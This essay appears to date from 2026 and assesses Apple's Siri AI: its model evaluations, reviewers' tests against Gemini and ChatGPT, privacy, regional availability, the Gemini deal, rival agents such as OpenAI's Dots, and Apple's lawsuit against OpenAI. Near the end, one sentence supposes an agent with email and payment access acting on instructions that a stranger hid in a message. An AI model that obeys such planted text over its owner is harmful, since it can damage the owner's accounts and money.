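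Apple's in-house graders compared the new models with its 2025 models. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answer on 64.7% of text prompts and its predecessor's on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For AFM 3 Core, the result was 45.6% to 23.3%. Graders were roughly 10% more satisfied with AFM 3 Cloud Pro's text answers than with AFM 3 Cloud's. These are large improvements in a year, but Apple published no comparison with ChatGPT or Gemini itself, so the figures can't show that its models are the best.

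### How Siri AI handles one request

Suppose someone says, "Find my flight to Austin and text Nicki when it lands." Apple names the parts of the system that would handle this request but not the exact order they work in, so some of the sequence below is inference.

1. The phone turns the speech into text, and a language model divides the request into two jobs, finding an arrival time and sending a message.
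2. The system orchestrator, the software that coordinates the work, searches the Spotlight index, the phone's own index of mail, messages, photos and other content. "Flight to Austin" can match an airline's email with the subject line "Your trip confirmation".
3. A model reads the email, either on the phone or on Private Cloud Compute.
4. The model extracts the flight number and the scheduled arrival time. The email won't mention a delay that arose later, so Siri AI would need to look up the current time on the web.
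5. The orchestrator turns to the App Toolbox, which appears to be its collection of the actions that apps offer. It picks the action for sending a text, and the model fills in the recipient and the wording.
6. The Messages app sends the text.

If the search in the second step brings up last year's trip to Austin by mistake, Nicki gets a message that states the wrong time as fact, and the sender may never have seen the email that the time came from.

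Apple can build these connections into Mail and Messages itself, but other companies have to add them to their own apps. Apple's developer guide *What's new in iOS 27* describes three ways to do this. An airline could use "entity schemas" to add each booking in its app to the Spotlight index. "Intent schemas" describe actions in a standard form, so users don't have to learn a fixed phrase. "View Annotations" link what is on the screen to a particular item, so Siri AI can work out what "this" refers to in "send this to Nicki".

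Developers will also be able to offer Siri up to 40 actions per app as tools, which a model on Private Cloud Compute can choose from when a user asks for something in ordinary language. But MacStories reports that Apple still called schemas the best option for developers, because it has already made sure that schemas respond properly. If a developer does none of this, Siri AI can do little in that app.

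### Finding things in a user's own data

In 2024 Apple demonstrated a Siri that most people never got to use, so reviewers had good reason to try the company's examples themselves. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s own claims* (2026) did this on a June beta, with requests about concert tickets, a themed party meal and files on a Mac, and called Siri AI "the real deal".

The technology writer David Pogue ran a much larger test. After using the beta all summer, he put 125 requests to the released version in launch week, including "What's my driver's license number?" and "What are people waiting on me for?" In *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, Snell (2026) quotes Pogue's conclusion that the new Siri is "a life changer". Snell agreed that it "really works", and thought the failures showed that Apple needed to connect Siri to more apps, including Health.

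Snell mentions "a few failures" but doesn't count them. Even a count would give only a rough idea of the success rate. If ten of the 125 requests had failed, the success rate would be 92%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 96%. Pogue also chose the requests himself after a summer of learning what the software could do, so most people's requests would probably suit it less well.

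*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), a log of a trip to Texas, gives a better idea of ordinary use, although Pogue picked a hectic day to show what Siri could do. While packing, he asks his watch for his flight time, and Siri gives him the flight number and an 11:15 departure. At the hotel desk, he asks for his loyalty number and gets it. He then asks which barbecue restaurant he went to on his last visit to Austin, and Siri works out the answer from his photos. Pogue later found the relevant photo.

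Siri failed to find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, apparently because Pogue had never labelled Cook's face in his photo library. It did find pictures of Pogue at Apple Park, Apple's campus. Pogue knew the photo existed, so he tried again in different words. A user who isn't sure may conclude that there is no such photo, which makes a failed search more misleading than an obvious error.

podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, had a similar success with the released version. She couldn't remember whether she had ever donated to the makers of an app called Blip. Within a second or two Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to make the donation. Two independent records make that answer more convincing than one would.

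These examples show that Siri AI can search personal data well, but not that it does so better than its rivals. In *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, Bhutani (2026) compared the two assistants using the first developer beta in June. He asked both to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message, check whether it would be open at the weekend, and arrange lunch there.

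Siri found the restaurant, looked up its hours, drafted an email and scheduled the lunch, all on the first try. Gemini didn't find the text message, although Bhutani had switched on its connection to Messages. It also failed several times to find a test invitation in his email. It got the opening hours right and wrote a reply, but put it in the chat instead of in an email draft. Bhutani spent about five minutes going back and forth with it.

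He then asked Siri to help plan his day. It picked out overdue tasks from an email from Asana, a service for organising work, and reminded him to reply to an invitation to a meeting of watch enthusiasts.

*Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* (Singh, 2026) appeared in the same publication, Android Authority, in October, after the release. Singh had expected Google's head start to make the comparison one-sided, but found that Siri AI fitted more naturally into his daily routine, while Gemini still felt cut off from the other apps on his phone. Android Authority's readers mostly use Google's system, so flattering Apple would be unlikely to please them. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, written during the beta period, also favoured Apple's approach.

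Apple's models learned partly from Gemini's answers, yet Siri AI beat Gemini at finding a text message. That suggests access to the phone's data mattered more than the quality of the model. This supports Cook's argument about the value of owning the operating system, but Google owns Android and could presumably build a better index of its own.

Siri AI's advantage also shrinks for people who use other companies' apps. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, based on a beta, reported that Siri found delivery updates only in Apple's Mail app, while the reviewer mainly used Gmail for email. Apple's index can also take a long time to build after installation, so the company recommends leaving the phone plugged in to speed this up.

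For people who keep their mail, calendar and photos in Apple's apps, Siri AI is probably the best mainstream assistant at using personal context. The comparisons with Gemini come from a few reviewers and don't cover every rival, but they agree with one another and fit what is known about how the system works.

### Acting inside apps

Siri's actions are harder to judge than its searches because a wrong action has consequences that a wrong search result usually doesn't. Pogue split a restaurant bill by photographing it, corrected a misheard word by voice, and sent his wife a photo by saying "Send this to Nicki". The user can check each of these short tasks immediately.

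Some simple commands seem to have got worse. podfeet, who relies on Siri during long walks, called it "very hit or miss" since the update to iOS 27. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, thought the released version very capable, but complained that it took several seconds to pause audio, which should be immediate. This may be because a system that can interpret almost any sentence has more to do before it acts, whereas the old Siri could match "pause" directly to a command. If so, Apple could fix the problem by having the new Siri match the most common commands directly too.

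Reviewers disagree about Siri AI's support for other companies' apps. In July, Federico Viticci of MacStories said the beta's lack of support for them was one reason he couldn't use Siri AI as his main assistant. By October, Singh thought Siri's connections to such apps were its main advantage over Gemini. The three extra months developers had to update their apps may explain part of the difference. The two reviewers also had different standards, since Singh was comparing Siri with another phone assistant, while Viticci was used to agents that work on a task for a long time without supervision.

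Viticci writes in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026) that the first version of Siri AI "can't be considered an 'agent'". People who expect a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT Work or Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which take on long-running tasks, will be disappointed, as he was at first. Siri could set several timers from one command, which is useful but not comparable to what those products do.

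Sparks (2026), in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, reached a similar conclusion about the July beta. He called Siri "solid" and agreed with the journalist Joanna Stern, who thought it very good after using it for a week. He said that what he does with Claude and connected tools would "run circles around" Siri, but he thought the comparison set a high bar and was beside the point, because Siri had at last become a serious AI product.

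That's a fair defence of Siri AI as an upgrade, but a poor defence of Cook's word "best", which invites this comparison. Apple describes AFM 3 Cloud Pro as suited to complex reasoning and the use of tools by agents, so Siri may be limited partly by what Apple allows it to do. A cautious company has good reasons to restrict an assistant that can read its owner's mail. Still, an assistant that does less isn't the best at taking actions, except for people who mainly want short, familiar tasks done. Even for them, Siri's trouble with simple commands is a serious drawback, because people make those requests most often.

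### Answering questions about the world

Siri AI is furthest behind on general knowledge and reasoning. In his September review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) wrote that Apple's models are "vastly behind" the leading ones on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. He couldn't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. In July he had said the models felt two years old.

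Others found it good enough to use in place of a chatbot. In *The New Siri AI*, the blogger bzamayo writes that he turned to Siri first for trivia while using a beta, and thought it could replace his everyday use of other chatbots. Pogue said the released version replaces most interactions with ChatGPT or Claude. For TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT*, published in September, the reviewer tried Siri on five jobs he normally gives to ChatGPT's voice mode, and it did them better than he had expected.

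These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because most people ask an assistant simple questions. Pogue asked which three old women in Greek mythology shared one eyeball, and Siri correctly named the Graeae, as a stronger model would have. A stronger model is better at researching a long report or comparing two complicated contracts, and people who do that every day tend to notice the difference far more than others do.

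Accuracy isn't always enough, even for simple questions. Pogue, very hungry and short of time, asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri directed him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, which turned out to be inside a locked federal building. The machine was no doubt where Siri said it was, but a person giving directions would have known the public couldn't walk in, or might at least have mentioned the building.

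The new Siri is clearly better than the old one. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* describes how the blogger tested the first developer beta with queries from the original Siri demonstration. Asked about the weekend, Siri AI showed events from his calendar and found another in a marketing email. In 2018, Apple's Siri treated the same query as a request for news, then fell back on a web search. Siri AI also answered "Take me drunk I'm home" with directions to his house.

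Stuff magazine asked Siri AI and two rivals the same ten questions, comparing it with Gemini in June, in *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, and with ChatGPT in July. Using identical questions is a good idea, but ten are too few to rank assistants of broadly similar ability, and both tests used betas. Stuff called Siri AI a positive step and, in July, "still very much a work-in-progress".

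The evidence on accuracy goes against Cook. Siri AI's advantage for everyday questions is convenience. iPhone owners can open it from any app with a swipe or the side button, and bzamayo preferred that to opening ChatGPT. Convenience may well win Apple many users. But Cook argued that people prefer a better product to an earlier one, and here Apple may benefit from people settling for a weaker model because it is easier to reach.

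### Privacy

Apple (2026) called Siri "the world's most private digital assistant" when it announced Siri AI. That is probably true among mainstream assistants. The Spotlight index and App Toolbox stay on the device, and Private Cloud Compute lets outsiders check much of what Apple says about its servers. Apple also says it doesn't train its models on people's private data or their interactions with Siri.

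Apple can't extend all of these protections to other companies' apps. If Siri uses a restaurant's app to book a table, the restaurant receives the booking and handles the details under its own policy. Engadget notes that users can stop Siri from searching particular apps, which limits some of this in advance.

The reviewers tested how useful Siri AI is, not whether Apple keeps its promises about data. The evidence for its privacy is therefore its design and the outside checks that design allows, which is still better than a company's word. Someone who runs an open-source model entirely on a home computer may have more privacy, but few people will go to that trouble, and the model doesn't come with an index of everything on their phone.

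### Who can use it

Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones, but not on the ordinary iPhone 15. It also runs on any iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip, the MacBook Neo and the Vision Pro headset. Recent Apple Watches can use it only when a supported iPhone is nearby.

Not all of these devices get the same Siri. In June, Apple listed the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models as the only phones that could run AFM 3 Core Advanced, which provides the expressive voices and the more accurate dictation. Apple's graders preferred the new dictation to the old by 44.7% to 17.6%, and dictation affects how well Siri understands a spoken request. An iPhone 16 owner who waited two years for the personal Siri therefore gets it without the new dictation, one of the larger improvements.

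Regional restrictions affect more people. Siri AI isn't available in China while Apple deals with regulatory requirements there. Aymeric (2026) notes in *Siri AI* that in the European Union, the assistant answers in French on Macs but is locked on iPhones. This is because the Digital Markets Act covers Apple's operating systems for the iPhone and iPad but not the one for the Mac.

Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) reported that Apple gave no end date when it announced the European delay in June. In October, Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) described the negotiations as stalled. Aymeric, citing Bloomberg, wrote that iPhone owners in the EU would have to wait until spring 2027 at the earliest, and that Apple had knowingly used the missing assistant to put pressure on Brussels. Apple says it is "deeply disappointed" for its European users. Both can be true,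 because a company may regret losing customers' goodwill and still find their impatience useful in a negotiation.

Apple's support pages still label the assistant "Siri AI (Beta)". Apple is being honest in warning people to expect mistakes, but the label also means it doesn't yet consider the product finished, which weakens Cook's defence of taking longer. Apple also warns that "usage limits may apply" to its AI writing tools, and some of the suggestions that Messages and Mail make from a conversation work only in English.

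ChatGPT has fewer such restrictions because people can use it in a web browser, on an old iPhone or on a phone that Apple didn't make. Siri AI's potential audience is still enormous, but Apple hasn't said how many people use it regularly. Snell, who writes about Apple for a living, admitted in September that he struggled to remember to use Siri AI because he had learned not to bother with the old Siri.

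## Whether Apple can rely on Google and keep its users

Siri AI depends on technology from Google, which also makes rival phones and a rival assistant. Apple also faces newer competition from personal agents that do chores from any phone or computer. If Google treats Apple badly, or if iPhone owners start relying on another company's agent, Apple's control of distribution may no longer make up for its late start.

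### What the January 2026 agreement covers

Apple and Google announced their agreement on 12 January 2026 in a joint statement on Google's blog (Google, 2026). They described a "multi-year collaboration" in which Apple's next foundation models would be based on "Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The companies said Apple had chosen Google after "careful evaluation" because Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. They also said Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

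In their statement, Apple and Google left out most of what an outsider would need to judge how dependent Apple is on Google. They didn't give the agreement's price or length, or explain how either company could end it. They also didn't say how soon Apple gets each new version of Gemini, or whether it could keep using models derived from Gemini after a split. According to Daring Fireball (2026), Apple declined to discuss the terms with CNBC, and Google referred CNBC back to the statement. When analysts asked about the deal later that month, Apple's executives gave what Fortune called "canned nonanswers". The price of about $1 billion a year, repeated in The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026), comes from earlier press reports.

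The companies didn't call the agreement exclusive, and Apple hasn't acted as though it were. Constellation Insights' *Google Gemini to power Apple Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that Apple already had a partnership with OpenAI, which put ChatGPT on its devices. In July, Chawake's *Apple talking to startup that could cram GPT-class AI into iPhone* (2026) described reported talks with PrismML, a start-up that claims to have fitted a very large language model onto an iPhone. These dealings don't show that Apple could drop Gemini cheaply, because a contract can let a buyer use other suppliers and still commit it to years of payments.

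AppleInsider (2026) reported that Google has confirmed it won't receive Apple's user data. That matters for competition as well as privacy, because if Google could study what iPhone owners ask Siri, Apple would be paying a rival to learn about its customers.

### A supplier that sells rival phones

Google develops Android, the operating system on most non-Apple smartphones. It also sells Pixel phones and offers Gemini as an assistant on Android and the iPhone. Every improvement in Siri AI makes those products a little less attractive, so Apple is paying Google to strengthen a competitor.

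Apple has had this problem before, with maps. From 2009 Google gave Android users spoken turn-by-turn directions, one of the best features of its maps, but kept supplying Apple with maps that lacked them. This was one of Apple's reasons for replacing Google's maps in 2012 with its own, which were so poor that Cook apologised. Google could do something similar with Gemini by giving Android phones each new model some months before iPhones, unless the contract prevents it.

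Google also has good reasons to keep Apple happy. It paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the US government's case against Google's search monopoly. That is about twenty times what Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. Google would be foolish to endanger the search deal over the much smaller Gemini one, or to push Apple towards OpenAI or Anthropic. Constellation Insights called the January agreement a big win for Google. A sudden cut-off therefore looks unlikely, and Apple should worry more about getting good technology slightly late.

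### How far Apple can replace Gemini

One view is that the company that makes the device keeps the customer. People buy an iPhone expecting the assistant to work, and few care whose model it uses. If models become interchangeable, Apple can switch to a cheaper or better one, and its users may notice only that Siri has improved. In a *Guardian* report that Tsai quotes, a commentator made a similar argument in financial terms, saying that partners such as Alphabet let Apple strengthen its AI without taking its rivals' risks.

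Apple's history with chips supports this view. It bought iPhone processors from Samsung while suing Samsung over phone designs, and later moved production to the Taiwanese company TSMC. In 2020 it began replacing Intel's processors in the Mac with its own. It also sued Qualcomm, which supplied the modems that connect iPhones to mobile networks, and settled in 2019. Customers stayed with Apple throughout. But Apple had to keep buying from Qualcomm while it developed its own modem, which it first released in a phone only in 2025, almost six years after it agreed to buy Intel's modem business.

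Apple owns Siri AI's index of personal data, its software for coordinating requests and its system for acting inside apps, so it could keep these parts if it changed supplier. It would have to adjust and retest them with a new model, but it wouldn't need to rebuild them from scratch.

The models are harder to replace, even those on the phone. Simon (2026) points out in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Google also had a part in the larger on-device model. But once that model is stored on a phone, it can run without Google's servers. If Apple has the right to keep using it, the model would still work after a split with Google, but would gradually fall behind newer ones.

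That right may depend on what the two companies mean by collaboration. In January they said that Apple's models would be "based on" Gemini. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reported that Apple emphasised joint development when it presented the models in June. Apple would presumably have a stronger claim to a model it had developed jointly than to one it rented, but this can't be confirmed without the contract.

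Apple depends on Google most for demanding requests, which run in Google's data centres. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) says they use a custom Gemini model. If the partnership broke down, Apple would need another model of similar quality and somewhere else to run it, while data-centre capacity is scarce.

It would also need a replacement for Gemini in training its smaller models. AI companies' standard terms generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so Apple would have to negotiate a separate agreement with a company such as Anthropic. An open-source model might avoid some of that trouble, but Apple would then have to do more of the development itself.

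Apple released Siri AI eight months after announcing the agreement, and it may have started work before then. A second change of supplier could go faster because the rest of the system now exists, but Apple would still have to train models, test them in many languages and fit them to its phones. It could probably manage this with a year's warning, which gives it some bargaining power but doesn't protect it from a sudden dispute.

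It is still unclear whether Apple is building a larger model of its own. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple saw Gemini as a temporary solution and was working on a model with about a trillion parameters, which it hoped to have ready for customers in 2026. Two months later Apple signed a multi-year agreement with Google, and it hasn't said publicly what became of the larger model. Cook's promise in January to continue developing Apple's own models could mean a rival to Gemini or just better small models for the phone, and the large rise in research spending is consistent with either.

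### Agents that work on any phone

The opposing view is that changing model suppliers won't help Apple if its customers become loyal to an agent instead. Herrera (2026) reports in *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* that Gene Munster, an investor in Apple, wrote after the November 2026 results that personalised agents are "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem". He thought Apple's managers clearly didn't want to talk about agents.

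OpenAI's version is Dots, a ChatGPT feature. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things using whichever accounts its owner connects, and it can act without being asked. OpenAI introduced Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and on 2 December opened them to those paying $20, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

Suppose a man asks his Dot to keep the kitchen stocked. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) explains that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so his can keep working while his phone is off. The Dot checks his past orders, opens the supermarket's website, fills a basket and asks him to approve the bill. His iPhone only shows him the request and sends back his answer. If he switches to an Android phone, the Dot will still know what he likes to buy.

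Someone who relies on Siri AI would lose much more by leaving, because the assistant and its index of personal data exist only on Apple's devices. The two sides disagree mainly about where an assistant's value comes from. Apple keeps the customer if it comes mostly from what is on the phone, but if it comes from what the agent has learned and the accounts it can use, the customer can take the agent to another phone.

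Meta's agent, Muse, was on the market before Dots, and Forlini calls it popular, though that doesn't show how many people trust it with regular tasks. Meta can promote an agent to the enormous audiences of its own apps, so Apple isn't the only company with a distribution advantage.

Agents like these are expensive to run. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, called their abilities "compute-heavy" in an interview about a month before the wider release. OpenAI has since started sending simpler tasks to cheaper models. It says its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in its own test, such as booking classes and ordering groceries. Forlini also relays reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion. The company could raise its prices or restrict Dots if the savings prove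 too small. But the agents' cost has fallen fast enough for OpenAI to cut the entry price by four-fifths in about two months, so Apple would be unwise to count on its rivals running out of money.

Apple could keep selling phones even if the agents succeed. People will still want a good screen, camera and battery, and Cook said in July that Apple makes the best hardware for AI, "whether using Apple Intelligence, including Siri AI, or third-party offerings". His example was customers who run agents on the Mac mini. iPhone revenue rose 17.5% in the September quarter, according to Tsai, which is no sign of customers leaving. But Dots launched only on 29 September, too late to have much effect on those sales.

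The greater threat is probably to Apple's services, which brought in 28% of its revenue but about 42% of its gross profit in the June quarter, based on the figures in Snell's transcript. Some of that money depends on people searching in Apple's browser, seeing advertisements in the App Store and buying digital goods inside apps. Someone whose Dot searches and shops on a remote computer does less of all three. Revenue from iCloud storage and repair plans would be safer.

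Makers of Windows PCs sold hundreds of millions of machines, but Microsoft and Intel made much of the profit because customers cared more about Windows and the processor than about the PC's brand. Apple is still far from that position because it makes both the iPhone and its operating system. It would move closer if people started choosing their AI agent first and treating the phone as secondary.

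### What the iPhone lets other agents do

Apple can restrict what another company's agent does on the iPhone itself. Other companies' apps can ask for access to the user's contacts, calendar, reminders and photos, but Apple has traditionally given them no way to read text messages, see another app's notifications or press buttons inside another app. It also limits what they can do in the background. Siri AI doesn't face the same limits because it is part of the operating system.

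These restrictions give Siri an advantage with information that exists only on the phone. If a friend recommended a restaurant by text, Siri AI can look for the message, while a Dot would normally need its owner to paste it in. The same applies to anything on screen in another app.

An agent in the cloud can get much of the rest elsewhere. In *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, Parvez (2026) reports that the two agents can access emails, logins and calendar events. If the supermarket customer keeps his mail in Gmail, his Dot can read it on Google's servers without Apple's permission. Some agents can also report phone notifications, Parvez adds, though Apple's usual rules would make that difficult on an iPhone.

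Removing an agent's app from the App Store would not keep the agent away from iPhone owners either. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots work through the office messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams, and that OpenAI plans to make them available by text message. An owner could then give a Dot instructions from the iPhone's own Messages app.

EU regulators may also force Apple to give other companies' agents some of Siri's access to the phone. Siri AI has been kept off iPhones in the European Union by a dispute over how Apple must support competing assistants under the Digital Markets Act. Apple says that open access would put users' security at risk, which is a serious concern, but the present restrictions also protect its own assistant.

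The delay has already given OpenAI a chance to win over iPhone owners. Forlini reports that Dots are now coming to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, so an iPhone owner in Paris can pay OpenAI for an agent before she can use the new Siri. If she spends the winter teaching a Dot her preferences, Apple will have to persuade her to switch when Siri AI arrives.

### OpenAI's device and the lawsuit

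OpenAI is also developing a hardware device with Jony Ive, who led the design of the iPhone before leaving Apple in 2019. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026) calls it an iPhone rival, while *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Stolen Hardware Secrets* (Park, 2026) describes a new type of device built around AI and says it has been delayed to 2027.

A successful device would let OpenAI get around Apple's restrictions, because OpenAI would decide what its agent could see and do on it. But OpenAI would have to persuade people to buy and carry another product, or to give up their iPhones. Even Apple failed to get many people to buy the HomePod or the Vision Pro, and OpenAI has no record in hardware.

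Apple sued OpenAI in a federal court in California on 10 July 2026. The other defendants are io Products, the hardware start-up that OpenAI acquired, and two former Apple employees. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing trade secrets* (South China Morning Post, 2026) identifies the employees as Tang Yew Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and the engineer Chang Liu. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple. Park says the suit doesn't name Ive, although *Apple calls OpenAI's hardware business 'rotten to its core'* (Bell, 2026) describes io Products as the company he leads.

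Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. The information allegedly includes presentations, prototype designs and supplier details. Apple also claims that employees brought prototypes to "show and tell" job interviews, and that OpenAI's senior leaders guided the effort. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, Constantin reports. Hiring on that scale shows how much OpenAI wants Apple's expertise, but it isn't evidence of theft, because people are free to take their general skills to a new employer.

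OpenAI says it isn't aware of any evidence that the complaint has merit, 9to5Mac reported on 1 September. By 23 October the defendants had agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). In such an inspection, specialists examine devices and accounts for copied files. Agreeing to one isn't an admission, and the findings could help either side.

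If Apple wins, the court could bar OpenAI from using any stolen designs, which might delay the device further. Dots would carry on as before, because they don't depend on OpenAI's hardware. The lawsuit also makes OpenAI an awkward alternative to Google. Apple had considered OpenAI as a supplier for Siri, but now calls its hardware business "rotten to its core".

### What Ternus has said and done

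John Ternus responded to the new devices on 9 September 2026, at his first iPhone launch as chief executive. He argued that the iPhone was ideally placed to become a hub for AI, as The News International's *Apple’s new CEO John Ternus says iPhone is the ideal device* (2026) reports. Popa (2026), in *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone*, joked that Ternus had described the perfect AI device and then revealed that Apple already sold it. In Popa's view, the truly new hardware amounted to a smaller version of Amazon's Echo Show. The joke is fair, but so is Ternus's point, because most people already carry a phone with a camera, a microphone and their personal data, and a new device has to offer something better.

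Apple has since launched that home display, its first, and made Siri AI central to it. The display gives people another place to use the assistant, but it doesn't address the competition from agents that act on their own.

On the earnings call of 2 November, an analyst asked Ternus about the shift towards agents such as Muse. Ternus acknowledged that Siri is "primarily request-based today", but said its design would let Apple expand its abilities substantially over time. He called agents "promising tools for users" and warned that people must fully understand what access they are giving. Herrera reports that neither Ternus nor the finance chief, Kevan Parekh, offered much detail about what comes next. Wamsi Mohan, an analyst at Bank of America, asked how to take Siri AI "to the next level".

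Ternus is right to be careful about access. An agent that can read email and spend money can do serious damage if it misinterprets its owner's request, or if a stranger hides instructions for it in a message. TechSpot points out that OpenAI introduced Dots less than a day after delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A slower company might avoid a serious mistake. But Cook made the same argument about chatbots, and some people are already using Muse instead of waiting for Apple.

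In private Ternus seems more hurried, and has reportedly pressed Apple's engineers to deliver an agentic Siri as early as 2027. Apple would then have to pay for the agent's computing, possibly for hundreds of millions of people. It has already said it will limit the use of some server-based features and change its iCloud plans, which used to be mainly for storage. Those limits would matter much more if Siri worked in the background all day, and Apple might have to charge for it, as OpenAI does.

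Apple's managers may disagree on how to proceed. AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) describes a November report of continuing internal battles, although the company appears to have kept to the approach that John Giannandrea set nearly a decade ago. Ternus has so far kept Google as a supplier and the iPhone at the centre of Apple's plans. He has changed the pace more than the strategy, and even at the faster pace Apple would release its agent months after Muse and Dots.
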